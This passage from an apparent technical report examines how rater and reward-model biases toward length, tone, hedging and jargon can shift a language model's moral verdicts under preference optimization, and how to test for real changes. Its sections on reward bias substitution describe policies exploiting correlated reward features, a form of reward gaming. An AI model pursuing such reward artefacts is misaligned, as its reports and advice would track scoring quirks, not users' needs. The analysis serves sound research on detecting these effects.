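Suppose that after training both probabilities are 0.7. The stance $z$ is still 0.4, but the bias $b$ is now 0. A developer who asked only the first question would see approval fall from 90 to 70 percent and might report a changed verdict. If instead $p_+ = 0.9$ and $p_- = 0.1$, the stance is 0 and the bias is 0.8. The first question alone would suggest firm support for reporting, but the two answers together give no evidence that the model favours either course.

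A flip pair doesn't show what causes the bias, because "yes" is a word, usually the first option in the prompt, and an affirmative answer. To separate the word from its position, Huang also varied which option came first. If $d_{\text{yes first}}$ and $d_{\text{no first}}$ are the biases in the two orders, then

$$b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}), \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}})$$

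If the model favours a particular word, that effect remains after averaging over the two orders of the answer options. A pull towards the first option changes sign when the order is reversed, so it cancels in the average and appears in the difference between the two orders.

The word "yes" still carries an affirmative meaning, so Huang replaced the answers with neutral labels, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. He tested every combination of three factors: whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", which letter meant yes, and which option came first. The eight combinations let him separately estimate the model's stance, its bias toward a letter, its bias toward a position, and its *attachment to the affirmative verdict*. A model with this attachment tends to answer yes whichever letter means yes and wherever that letter appears, so it too often answers that it both approves of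 and opposes the same action. This bias differs from sycophancy because no user has expressed a view.

### Two models with opposite problems

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had the largest yes–no contrast of any configuration, −0.91 when "yes" came first. It answered "no" almost regardless of whether the question asked about approving or opposing. A bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of the contrast, and a bias towards the last option for −0.21. Its bias towards the affirmative verdict was only 0.04, with an interval that included zero. Only 43 percent of the planned sets of matched yes/no answers were complete for this configuration, so these figures are tentative.

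GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, looked nearly unbiased on the same test when it used no reasoning. Its contrast was −0.08 and its word pull −0.03, and both intervals included zero. But when the labels were letters, its attachment to the affirmative verdict was 0.42 (interval 0.27 to 0.58), about the size of the bias in the worked example. Huang repeated the test with other sets of labels and three reasoning settings, and the attachment appeared in all 15 cases, ranging from 0.16 to 0.42. A yes/no question measures the pull of the word and the pull of the affirmative role together, so the two might be cancelling out in Luna's case.

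But the size of Luna's attachment depended on how Huang reversed the question. He first changed only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose". In a follow-up, he rewrote the whole question so that one version asked about the first course of action and the other about its alternative. Luna's attachment then fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that included zero, and its yes–no contrast grew from −0.08 to −0.35.

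The follow-up also changed the average stance of some models. Luna's hardly moved, but Sonnet 4.5's rose by 0.18 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.22, both clearly different from zero. These shifts occurred without any retraining, so a developer who found a shift of 0.2 after training, using only one way of reversing the question, should not yet attribute it to the training.

All 23 configurations had at least one component of response bias whose interval excluded zero. Twenty still did after a correction for the large number of comparisons and the exclusion of effects of 0.05 or less. Newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones.

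### Changes in one measure without the other

Huang's comparisons of reasoning settings are close to the before-and-after comparison a developer would want, because the same model answers the same questions in both conditions. The figures below are changes from no reasoning to the named setting, and an asterisk marks changes whose interval includes zero.

| Model and setting | Yes–no contrast | Stance on the ruler | Stance from paired yes/no questions |
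|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning on | +0.70 | −0.04* | +0.04* |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, high reasoning | −0.01* | +0.19 | +0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | +0.28 | −0.02* | +0.32 |

Reasoning removed most of Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no" without detectably changing its average stance. A test with single questions would still have shown many changed answers. Luna's yes–no contrast did not change, but both measures of its stance moved towards the cost–benefit course, which looks like a real change in its verdicts.

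For Opus 5 the two measures of stance disagree. One possible reason lies in the formula Huang fitted to the flip pairs:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the pull, and $s$ describes how gradually the model's answers shift from one side to the other as its stance changes. A small $s$ means even a slight leaning produces nearly unanimous answers. With $s = 0.2$ and $m = 0.3$, the pull produces a bias $b$ of 0.64 at a stance of zero. At a stance of 0.6, the same pull produces a bias of only 0.17, because the model supports the course in most of its answers either way. A test of easy questions would therefore make this model look almost unbiased.

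The formula also implies that the pull has some effect on $z$. At a stance of 0.6, the pull lowers $z$ from 0.91 to 0.81. A change in $s$ also changes $z$, and Opus 5's answers became far more decisive with reasoning. So $z$ can change while the ratings behind θ stay the same. But if the formula holds, a pull of this kind can shrink $z$ but cannot change its sign, because the two shifts are equal and opposite. A change in the sign of $z$ is therefore better evidence of a changed verdict than a decrease in its size.

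When a model becomes more decisive, some users still receive different advice. It seems best to report this as a change in how often the model gives a verdict, separately from any change in which course of action it rates higher.

Sometimes every measure shows that two models differ. Gemini 3 Flash's stance on a dilemma set in Rwanda was 0.99 in favour of the sacrificial course, while the other models averaged −0.67. It favoured that course whether high or low numbers meant "acceptable", and also when it answered in its own words. Huang read about 20 of its raw answers to the three most unusual dilemmas and concluded that the difference was in content.

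### Letting the model answer in its own words

A developer can avoid labels by having the model write what it would do. Huang tried this with 12 instructions, one of which told the model that it must decide and should state a single course of action in its own words. A second model then recorded which course the first model chose, or that it made no clear commitment. This second model doesn't have to judge the dilemma itself.

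Huang collected 23,035 replies from 21 configurations and had models from two companies transcribe them. Both transcribers found the same commitment in 97.5 percent of the replies. They never recorded opposite choices, and all 159 of their disagreements were about whether a reply made a choice at all. Huang also read 120 replies, mostly hard cases, without seeing the transcribers' labels, and found one in which he and a transcriber recorded opposite choices. It is thus much easier to tell which choice a reply makes than to decide when it hedges too much to count as a choice. However, the high rate of commitment is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, in which nobody tells the model that it must decide.

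For each configuration, Huang compared how strongly the model favoured the cost–benefit course in each dilemma according to the free text and the ruler. The median correlation was 0.87, and the correlation between the free text and the paired yes/no questions was also 0.87. This is good evidence that the methods rank the dilemmas alike, but it doesn't show that they give the same average level, because one measure could be consistently 0.3 higher without changing the ranking. A developer should therefore look for the same change in each measure and not rely on the correlation between them.

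### Whether length changes the values expressed

Free-text answers reintroduce the features that raters reward, and length is the easiest to vary. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values in short and long answers from the base and chat versions of five families of small models. They mainly used 1,360 everyday dilemmas that list values for each possible action. For instance, telling others about an illness might be listed with honesty and courage, and keeping quiet with privacy and independence.

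In the short condition, the model only picked an action. Nair and Wang then estimated how much it preferred each of 301 values, using an algorithm for ranking players in team games. The algorithm treats each action's list of values as a team and the chosen action's team as the winner, so a value that is repeatedly on the winning team gains points. In the long condition, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared.

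The correlation between the short and long preferences was weak, and only modestly higher in the chat models. The two conditions measure different things, so the weak correlation does not by itself show that a model's values depend on how much it writes. A model could recommend disclosing the illness and still begin with privacy, because most people would raise privacy first.

Comparing long answers with one another avoids this difficulty, since they are scored the same way. On the everyday dilemmas, preferences from answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed fairly well, and preferences from answers with 5 arguments agreed less well with both. Agreement was generally lower on 63 questions about public issues such as crime and automation. Length may therefore affect which values a model puts first. But a value that the model would rank twelfth never appears in a list of five arguments, so its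 score comes from a different set of dilemmas at each length, which could produce some of the disagreement. Repeated answers of the same length also varied, especially for the model OLMo, so not all the variation between lengths is due to length.

These comparisons show that the amount of text about a value is a poor guide to the model's preference, but not that a longer answer reaches a different verdict. Arguments for the values a model preferred less tended to be more specific, meaning here that they had more layers of supporting points and replies. This was sometimes because the model had added counterarguments. Qwen2-7B ranked avoiding conflict well below respect and trust, but its arguments for avoiding conflict scored as more specific because the model then rebutted them. A scoring method that treated detail as a sign of support would put the model's preferences in the wrong order.

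### A working test for a changed verdict

Suppose a developer compares a model before and after training, or two models trained with different raters. These results suggest counting a difference between them as a changed verdict if it meets four conditions:

1. It appears in equivalent forms of the question. The developer should ask about both courses, reverse the order, replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, and collect ratings as well as choices.
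2. It remains when the answers have the same length and tone.
3. It appears in free text, with refusals and non-committal answers counted separately.
4. It appears in what the model chooses to do as well as in what it says is right.

The first condition should include a rewritten question as well as a changed verb, given what happened to the stance of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The developer must also keep any opinion the user expresses constant, and should vary which option means doing nothing, since both can bias a model's answer.

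If two models give different advice at their usual lengths but the same advice at 200 words, their users will still get different advice. Comparing them at matched lengths shows that the difference depends on length, which is information required for the debunking argument. A simple way to do this is to ask both models for plain-toned answers at several fixed lengths and compare the answers at each length.

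Refusals should be counted separately from verdicts because small changes in settings can affect how often a model refuses. Huang found that one configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all 480 rating questions about the vet, while two others refused at least 471 of them. The difference was a setting that let the model reason, though it typically produced only about seven tokens of reasoning. A developer who treated each refusal as a verdict against the act would have recorded hundreds of changed verdicts.

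The evidence for the fourth condition is weaker. Huang's study collected models' answers about what they approved of or would do, and Nair and Wang's had models pick an action from a description, so neither study had a model carry out an action. To test this with the friend's theft, a developer could give the model a simulated mailbox, ask it to deal with the theft, and see whether it writes to the charity's board or only to the friend.

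All four comparisons also need a baseline for how much a model's answers ordinarily vary. When Huang sent identical prompts again after a few days or weeks, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8 percent of the time, Haiku 4.5 97.5 percent and Luna 85.6 percent. If 14 percent of Luna's answers to these questions changed after training, that would be within its ordinary variation, but the same change in Sonnet 4.5 would be far above its usual 1.2 percent.

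A difference that meets the conditions shows that the models behave differently in a stable way, but not that they hold different beliefs. A model might have learned the standard answer to a famous dilemma from its training data and repeat it in every form of the question, and Huang considers it plausible that his models had seen the material before. Failing the conditions does not prove that a model has no view, because even a small influence can decide the answer to a closely balanced question. Oh and Demberg warn against treating models as if they had values in the way people do, and the test cannot settle whether they do. What matters to a user who follows the advice is whether the model would have advised keeping quiet about the theft if its raters had liked a different style.

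## How biases about length and tone enter the reward

Preference optimization trains a model to earn higher reward, so raters' liking for warm or long answers can change a verdict through this training only if the reward also favours such answers. But the reward can favour them even when raters do not. A *rater bias* is a surface bias in the choices of people, or of a model that judges in their place. A *reward-model bias* occurs when the reward model's scores favour a feature more or less than those choices do.

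The distinction affects the debunking argument. On two of Coyne's three accounts of what ratings are for, a taste for warmth can be legitimate, either because the designers share it or because a representative panel chose it. Neither reason applies to a preference that nobody held and that came only from training the reward model.

### Scores that people would not have given

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They used *counterfactual pairs*, two answers that differ in one feature and as little else as possible. For each pair, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Because GPT-4o rewrote both answers, any general polish or damage from rewriting should affect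 them about equally. In their example of jargon, exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure in one answer and "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" in the other.

The study used 100 pairs per feature and four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers, because the questions required expertise in language processing. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the answer with more of the feature gets the higher score. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the reward model and the human majority pick different answers.

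The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1 percent of pairs, whereas the human majority chose it in 33.7 percent. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 percent. This is a bias even though the reward models favored jargon in less than half of pairs, because they were almost indifferent to it and people disliked it. The reward models scored lists higher in 89.5 percent of pairs, but this strong preference involved little bias because people liked lists about as much. Miscalibration averaged 39.4 percent over all five features.

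Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in a feature between two answers with the choice between them. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Squaring these gives roughly 13 percent and 1 percent of the variation in choices, so the features left most of the variation unexplained. The opposite signs show that, on average, people were slightly less likely to choose answers with the features that the reward models favored.

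This is good evidence that part of the bias arises in the reward model and not in the raters. It is weaker than it looks because the people in the study were not the ones whose ratings had trained the reward models. Participants also had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them less tolerant of padding than a hurried contractor would be. They often disagreed, too. Judging from the agreement figures for length, only about one in six of the pairs with a clear majority was unanimous, so some of the miscalibration must be noise in the human votes. This noise affects skew less because skew is averaged over pairs.

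The original ratings favoured some of the features. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer was formatted as a list, raters chose it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 percent, although people who saw jargon in isolation mostly rejected it. The results probably differ because technical vocabulary in ordinary answers often comes with knowledge of the subject. When raters pick the more knowledgeable answer, their choices will contain more jargon even if they don't like it, and a reward model can predict those choices fairly well by scoring the vocabulary.

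*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with their own raters, which avoids the mismatch between groups of people. The team trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the forum StackExchange, using its members' votes as ratings. On pairs kept back for testing, the votes correlated with length and formatting marks, and the models' predictions correlated with both more strongly.

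Very early in training, a model correctly predicted 82 percent of the pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57 percent of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. With more training, its accuracy rose on the pairs where the shorter answer won and stayed about the same on the others. This suggests that a model can rely on length long before it learns what makes a short answer good, because length is easy to detect and voters usually prefer the longer answer.

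### How tone compares with moral content

Since tone and moral content add to the same score, it helps to know how much each is worth. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured this with what they call *feature imprint*. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in a dataset of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic for 19 features. Two were *target features*, the values that the data were supposed to teach, namely helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were *spoiler features*, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn to reward by accident. They then fitted a regression:

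$$r(t) = \alpha + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward for text $t$, and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it does not. The constant $\alpha$ varies by prompt, so the regression compares answers to the same prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the reward that the features don't explain. The imprint $\beta_\tau$ is how many points feature $\tau$ adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

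In a small open reward model trained partly on this dataset, harmlessness had an imprint of 2.09 and eloquence had an imprint of 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that leads by 2.09 points wins about 89 percent of comparisons, and an answer that leads by 0.81 points wins about 69 percent. A plain harmless answer would therefore usually beat an eloquent harmful one. But the imprints add up, so three spoiler features with imprints as large as eloquence's would together outweigh harmlessness.

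An earlier version of the reward model, not yet trained on the dataset, had imprints of −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. In this case, training on ratings reduced the influence of eloquence, a surface feature. But the regression cannot fully separate harmlessness from gentleness. If GPT-4 Turbo tends to label gentle answers as harmless, some of the reward for gentleness is counted as reward for harmlessness. Revel and colleagues also rewrote texts and found that a more positive tone often made the reward model depart further from the human choices.

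Raters seem to have had only a slight bias about length in this dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports an average of 956 characters for the chosen texts and 940 for the rejected ones. Entries in the dataset include the earlier conversation, which is the same on both sides. If the counts include it too, the gap is a larger fraction of the final answer, but still only 16 characters. The paper concludes that single features have weak effects on their own and matter more in combination. Giving its best model an answer's length as a separate input raised the share of choices predicted correctly from 72 to 75 percent, while a toxicity score brought it to 78 percent. A small average gap could also hide opposite preferences, for instance if raters liked long explanations but short refusals. Either way, a claim that raters reward length needs checking for each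 set of ratings.

The bias toward confident wording is more consistent. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When they hedged a correct answer this way, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percent on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models significantly favoured the one without the hedge. A similar bias would lower the reward for moral advice that admits doubt.

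The same study found that rewards depend on how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models. For each of ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable the model found an answer and subtracted the median for the other nine:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

$s_m(y \mid x)$ is the log probability that model $m$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A high $\Delta s_m$ means that the answer is typical of model $m$ in particular, not just of ordinary prose. Across 4,800 answers, the correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. For individual language models, it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds to 4 to 16 percent of the variation in reward rankings.

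Some of that may reflect quality, because answers typical of a better model may be better. The correlations also don't show where the bias came from. Raters can like a model's style without knowing which model wrote the answer, or the reward model may have learned to favour that style from whichever models supplied the chosen answers. In either case, a developer could inflate a policy's rewards by pairing it with a reward model that favours its style.

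### What happens when developers correct a bias

Further training can reduce a reward model's biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models on 500 to 1,000 new pairs for each unwanted feature. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one raters had originally chosen, and the other was the rejected answer rewritten to show the feature. The average gap in skew between the reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Miscalibration fell clearly for jargon and vagueness but rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, for lists and agreement with the user.

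Corrections for length bias can also go too far. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem along with a correct one, which was either concise or padded to well over twice the length. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and, it seems, created the opposite preference. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and hedging by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations. This method failed for the bias toward agreeing with the user, and they consider sensitivity to models' styles similarly hard to correct.

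A correction that works as intended on one feature may still cause trouble elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\, \frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

$R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 8, the highest value used, the penalty subtracts 8 points for every 100 tokens.

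As the penalty rose, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170 on average. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels, so the penalty caused those changes.

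Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. When a developer suppresses one biased feature, optimization shifts to others that are correlated with it. Hedges add words, and reward models tend to score them lower, so pressure to be brief gives the policy a second incentive to drop them. The large fall in accuracy may also be because shorter answers leave less room for reasoning.

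Standard tests can easily miss such a shift because they check the corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, whereas the policy learns from the answers it writes during training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the fixed collection alone can distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. Their proof constructs four reference policies for which all such scores are identical. After training, one has improved cleanly, one has improved but gained a new bias, one has exchanged one bias for another without benefit, and one has become worse. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to train a policy on the corrected reward and measure several features of what it then writes. None of the 30 published works on correcting such biases that Lamparth and colleagues examined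 reported enough to establish a clean success.

Scale may help more than targeted corrections do. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between a reward model's predictions and style tended to decline as the model and its training data grew. When they used the reward models to select the best of 256 answers, models with more training selected shorter ones. This is evidence that reward models don't have to exaggerate surface features.

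But a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would reproduce their biases exactly. Scale can therefore remove the exaggeration without reducing the rater bias itself. The amount of rater bias seems to depend on who does the rating. Wang and colleagues tested their models against three sets of subjective ratings, with and without a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. The adjustment made a considerable difference for ratings by anonymous visitors to a chatbot comparison site and by GPT-4, but almost none for ratings by trained annotators who followed detailed guidelines.

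### When raters are inconsistent

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings are faulty because raters have no preference to report, or make one up on the spot. They cite a 1964 survey in which people who were asked the same political questions at different times often gave essentially random answers. They also analyzed two public datasets of ratings. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

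The reversals alone could be due to noise, since leaving out any group of raters will reverse the labels on some prompts where opinion was almost evenly split. But Ghafouri and colleagues say that the inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction, so it does not average out. This makes it a bias in the harm labels, though it may not reflect anyone's views. For example, someone who answers at random on a 100-point scale averages about 50, which pulls down the average for a prompt that careful raters place at 80. The consistent raters may also have different values from the others. The reversed labels are not evidence of a surface bias, because by themselves they do not connect the errors to the length or tone of an answer.

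Removing inconsistent raters would not remove a surface bias. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. A rater with the second understanding could choose the warmer answer every time and pass any test of consistency. The finding does suggest that the selection of raters can change moral labels directly, even when style plays no part.

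### From a biased reward to a verdict

For raters' tastes to affect verdicts through preference optimization, the reward has to contain a surface bias. (The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning could transmit a taste separately.) But a surface bias in the reward does not imply any change in verdicts, and in a simple case there is none. Suppose that the reference policy chooses its verdict $v$ and its style $s$ independently, and that the reward is the sum of a part for the verdict, $u(v)$, and a part for the style, $b(s)$. The optimal policy is then

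$$\pi^*(v,s) \propto \left[\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\, e^{u(v)/\beta}\right] \left[\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\, e^{b(s)/\beta}\right]$$

The style bonus appears only in the second bracket, so however large it is, it changes the wording of the policy's advice but not how often the policy advises reporting a friend's theft. This result depends on both assumptions. It fails if, for example, warm answers already tend to advise keeping quiet, or if the reward model gives a larger bonus for warmth when the advice is lenient.

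The experiments on reward models leave this question open. Bharadwaj and colleagues designed their pairs to have the same content, and Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with verifiable answers. Lamparth and colleagues come closest to moral advice. They studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a reward for length might discourage them. When the researchers asked separately for a two-way verdict, it was associated with a difference of only 15 characters, and the confidence interval just included zero.

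## What happens when style and moral stance are correlated

A bonus for style doesn't change verdicts if style and verdict are independent under the reference policy and the reward is the sum of a style term and a verdict term. The first condition probably fails for real answers. People often soften bad news, for example, so a model that learned from their writing may answer "no" more often when it hedges than when it is blunt. In a *style–stance correlation* like this one, answers with some surface feature take one side more often than answers without it. If training then makes the model hedge more, it may also make the model answer "no" more often.

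### A reward for tone alone

Suppose that raters care only about style, so the reward is a bonus $b(s)$ that depends on an answer's style $s$ and not on its verdict $v$. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(b(s)/\beta)$ and rescales. All answers in one style get the same factor, so the mix of verdicts within that style stays the same. Only the shares of the styles change, which gives

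$$P^*(v) = \sum_s P_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\, P^*(s)$$

where every probability refers to answers to a single prompt.

Take a borderline question, such as whether someone may lie to a dying parent about a family quarrel. Before training, half of the model's answers hedge. The hedged ones say "permissible" 40 percent of the time and the blunt ones 60 percent. Raters like hedging, and training raises the share of hedged answers to 90 percent. Out of 100 answers:

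| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged, "permissible" | 20 | 36 |
| Hedged, "not permissible" | 30 | 54 |
| Blunt, "permissible" | 30 | 6 |
| Blunt, "not permissible" | 20 | 4 |
| All "permissible" | 50 | 42 |

The verdict is now "permissible" in 42 of the model's answers instead of 50, although no rater preferred either verdict. If the verdict had been "permissible" in half of the hedged answers and half of the blunt ones, the total would have stayed at 50 no matter how large the bonus was.

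The verdict moves because of the KL penalty. The model could have earned the same bonus by hedging 90 percent of the time and still answering "permissible" 50 times out of 100. But it would then also have had to change the mix of verdicts within each tone, which would have incurred a larger penalty than giving more of the hedged answers it already had. This holds whether the tone leads to the verdict or the verdict to the tone.

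With two styles, the change in the rate of "permissible" verdicts equals the change in the share of hedged answers times the difference in that rate between hedged and other answers. Here the share of hedged answers rises by 40 percentage points, and the verdict is "permissible" 20 points less often in hedged answers, so the change is 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08. A model that always hedged would say "permissible" 40 percent of the time, so no bonus for hedging could push the rate lower than that.

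With a weak KL penalty, even a slight rater preference for hedging can make a model hedge much more often. At β = 0.1, if raters chose the hedged answer over an equally good blunt one 55 percent of the time, the share of hedged answers would rise from 50 to 90 percent. The effect on moral verdicts would then depend mostly on how strongly tone and verdict are correlated.

This derivation is original to this report, and its prediction has not been tested on a real model. It assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that every answer has one clear style and one clear verdict. Real training adjusts weights that affect many answers at once, so the mix of verdicts within each style could also change.

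The least realistic assumption is that raters ignore the verdict. Suppose they also dislike the verdict "permissible", strongly enough that training divides its odds by 20 within each style. Hedged answers would then say "permissible" about 3 percent of the time and blunt ones about 7 percent. The gap between the styles would shrink from 20 percentage points to 4, which is the most that a change of tone could shift the rate of "permissible" verdicts. So a preference for hedging would change little on a question like theft from a charity, where raters presumably favour one verdict strongly. It could have the most effect on questions where the ratings don't strongly favour either verdict.

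### When the reward model treats the verdict as a sign of tone

In the example, the reward itself never favoured a verdict, but a reward model can learn to favour one even if its raters didn't. The model has to detect hedging from the text, and it will miss some. If hedged answers tend to say "not permissible", that verdict is evidence of hedging the model missed, so the model can predict raters' choices slightly better by rewarding the verdict. This is *proxy learning*, as opposed to the *reweighting* above.

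*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how preference optimization comes to rely on features that only accompany what raters care about. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) calls these features *spurious* and calls the features that determine the choice *core*. In both papers, the core feature is an answer's quality and the spurious one is something like length. Here, style is the core feature because raters respond to it, and the moral verdict is spurious because it is only correlated with style. The same mathematics applies because it depends only on the differences between chosen and rejected answers.

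The analysis uses a simplified policy that gives each feature a weight, and it assumes that training has not yet driven the scores of the two answers far apart. For one style feature and one stance feature, the solution that Moya and colleagues derive for DPO reduces to

$$w_{\text{stance}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\overline{a^2}\;\overline{t} \;-\; \overline{a t}\;\overline{a}}{\overline{a^2}\;\overline{t^2} \;-\; \left(\overline{a t}\right)^2}$$

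where $w_{\text{stance}}$ is the weight that training adds to the stance. In each pair, $a$ is the chosen answer's style minus the rejected one's, $t$ is the same difference in stance, and a bar means the average over all pairs. The average $\overline{t}$ is the *value gap* between chosen and rejected answers. Moya and colleagues prove that if either $\overline{t}$ or $\overline{at}$ differs from zero, the weight on the spurious feature is "generically" nonzero. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not remove it.

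The generic result has an exception when raters respond only to style and the stance difference is a fixed multiple $k$ of the style difference plus unrelated variation. In that case, $\overline{t} = k\,\overline{a}$ and $\overline{at} = k\,\overline{a^2}$, so the two terms in the numerator are equal and the weight on stance is zero. Multiple regression also gives stance no weight here, because stance explains nothing about the ratings once style is included. A correlation between style and stance is therefore not enough for proxy learning. Either the reward model must measure style imperfectly, or training must stop early. Stopping early matters because each feature first gains weight in proportion to its own average difference, and the correction for overlap comes later.

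Errors in measuring style increase $\overline{a^2}$ but not $\overline{at}$, so the terms no longer cancel. Suppose hedging and "permissible" have a correlation of −0.2, as in the example, and measurement error increases the variance of the differences in hedging by 50 percent. The formula then gives "permissible" a penalty about one tenth the size of the bonus for hedging. Adding this penalty to the example lowers the share of "permissible" from 42 percent to about 37 percent.

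Comparing answers in the same tone separates the two effects. Reweighting leaves the share of "permissible" verdicts at 40 percent among hedged answers and 60 percent among blunt ones. With proxy learning, the shares fall to about 35 percent and to 54 percent. A test that counts only changes that persist at matched length and tone would therefore detect proxy learning and miss reweighting. Yet reweighting accounts for more of the changed advice in the example, and it gives a debunker a clearer case because neither the act nor even the reward for the verdict has changed.

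Networks learn proxies in controlled experiments. *Selective Tie Learning* trained a small Llama model on pairs in which the preferred answer was always the safe one and usually also had more emoji, then tested it on pairs where the safe answer usually had fewer. The training data also included *ties*, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature, with the winner picked at random. With 500 randomly chosen ties, the model favoured the safe answer in 59.3 percent of the test pairs. With the 500 ties whose two answers differed most in score after ordinary training, it did so in 68.4 percent. On a similar task about recommending hotels, the figures were 74.6 and 92.1 percent. The choice of ties therefore matters, but even with the better ties, the model in the safety task still relied heavily on emoji instead of safety.

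For moral questions, a natural tie would be two answers that give the same verdict for the same reasons in different tones. Training on such pairs should shrink the bonus for tone and so weaken both reweighting and proxy learning. But it is hard to know whether two answers are morally equivalent. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the earlier paper, a commenter raises the case of a developer who can only check whether answers look good on careful inspection. According to the reply, ties can't take the model beyond that standard, but they can reduce its reliance on cruder signs.

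Style differences can also interfere directly with learning content. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained models to recall facts, using a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was factually right and differed only in length, format or wording. DPO still trained the model away from these answers, and accuracy did not improve. Accuracy rose when Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed the labels on the style-only pairs and weighted those pairs to cancel the push on style. For instance, if two pairs in five contain a real error, each of the three reversed pairs gets a weight of 2/3.

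The researchers conclude that ordinary training had suppressed correct knowledge along with the style. When a blunt "report it" loses to a warm "report it", training might similarly suppress the verdict along with the bluntness. But both answers give the same verdict, so much of training's effect on the verdict should cancel out. The experiment also shows that training interfered with recall, not that it reversed anything the model treated as true.

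### Why the correlation must hold within a prompt

A correlation between style and verdict can be large across a whole dataset and still have no effect on training. Suppose a model hedges in 80 percent of its answers about assisted dying and calls it permissible in 70 percent of them. About stealing from a charity, it hedges 20 percent of the time and says "permissible" 5 percent of the time. On each question, its verdict doesn't depend on whether it hedges. With equal numbers of answers to each question, the model says "permissible" in 57 percent of its hedged answers and 18 percent of its blunt ones. But a bonus for hedging would only make it hedge more on both questions, and it would still say "permissible" 70 and 5 percent of the time.

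The optimal policy divides up probability separately for each prompt, so more hedging about theft cannot take probability away from answers about assisted dying. Each pair in the preference data likewise contains two answers to the same prompt. Anything that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic or how controversial it is, is the same for both answers and cancels out of the difference between them.

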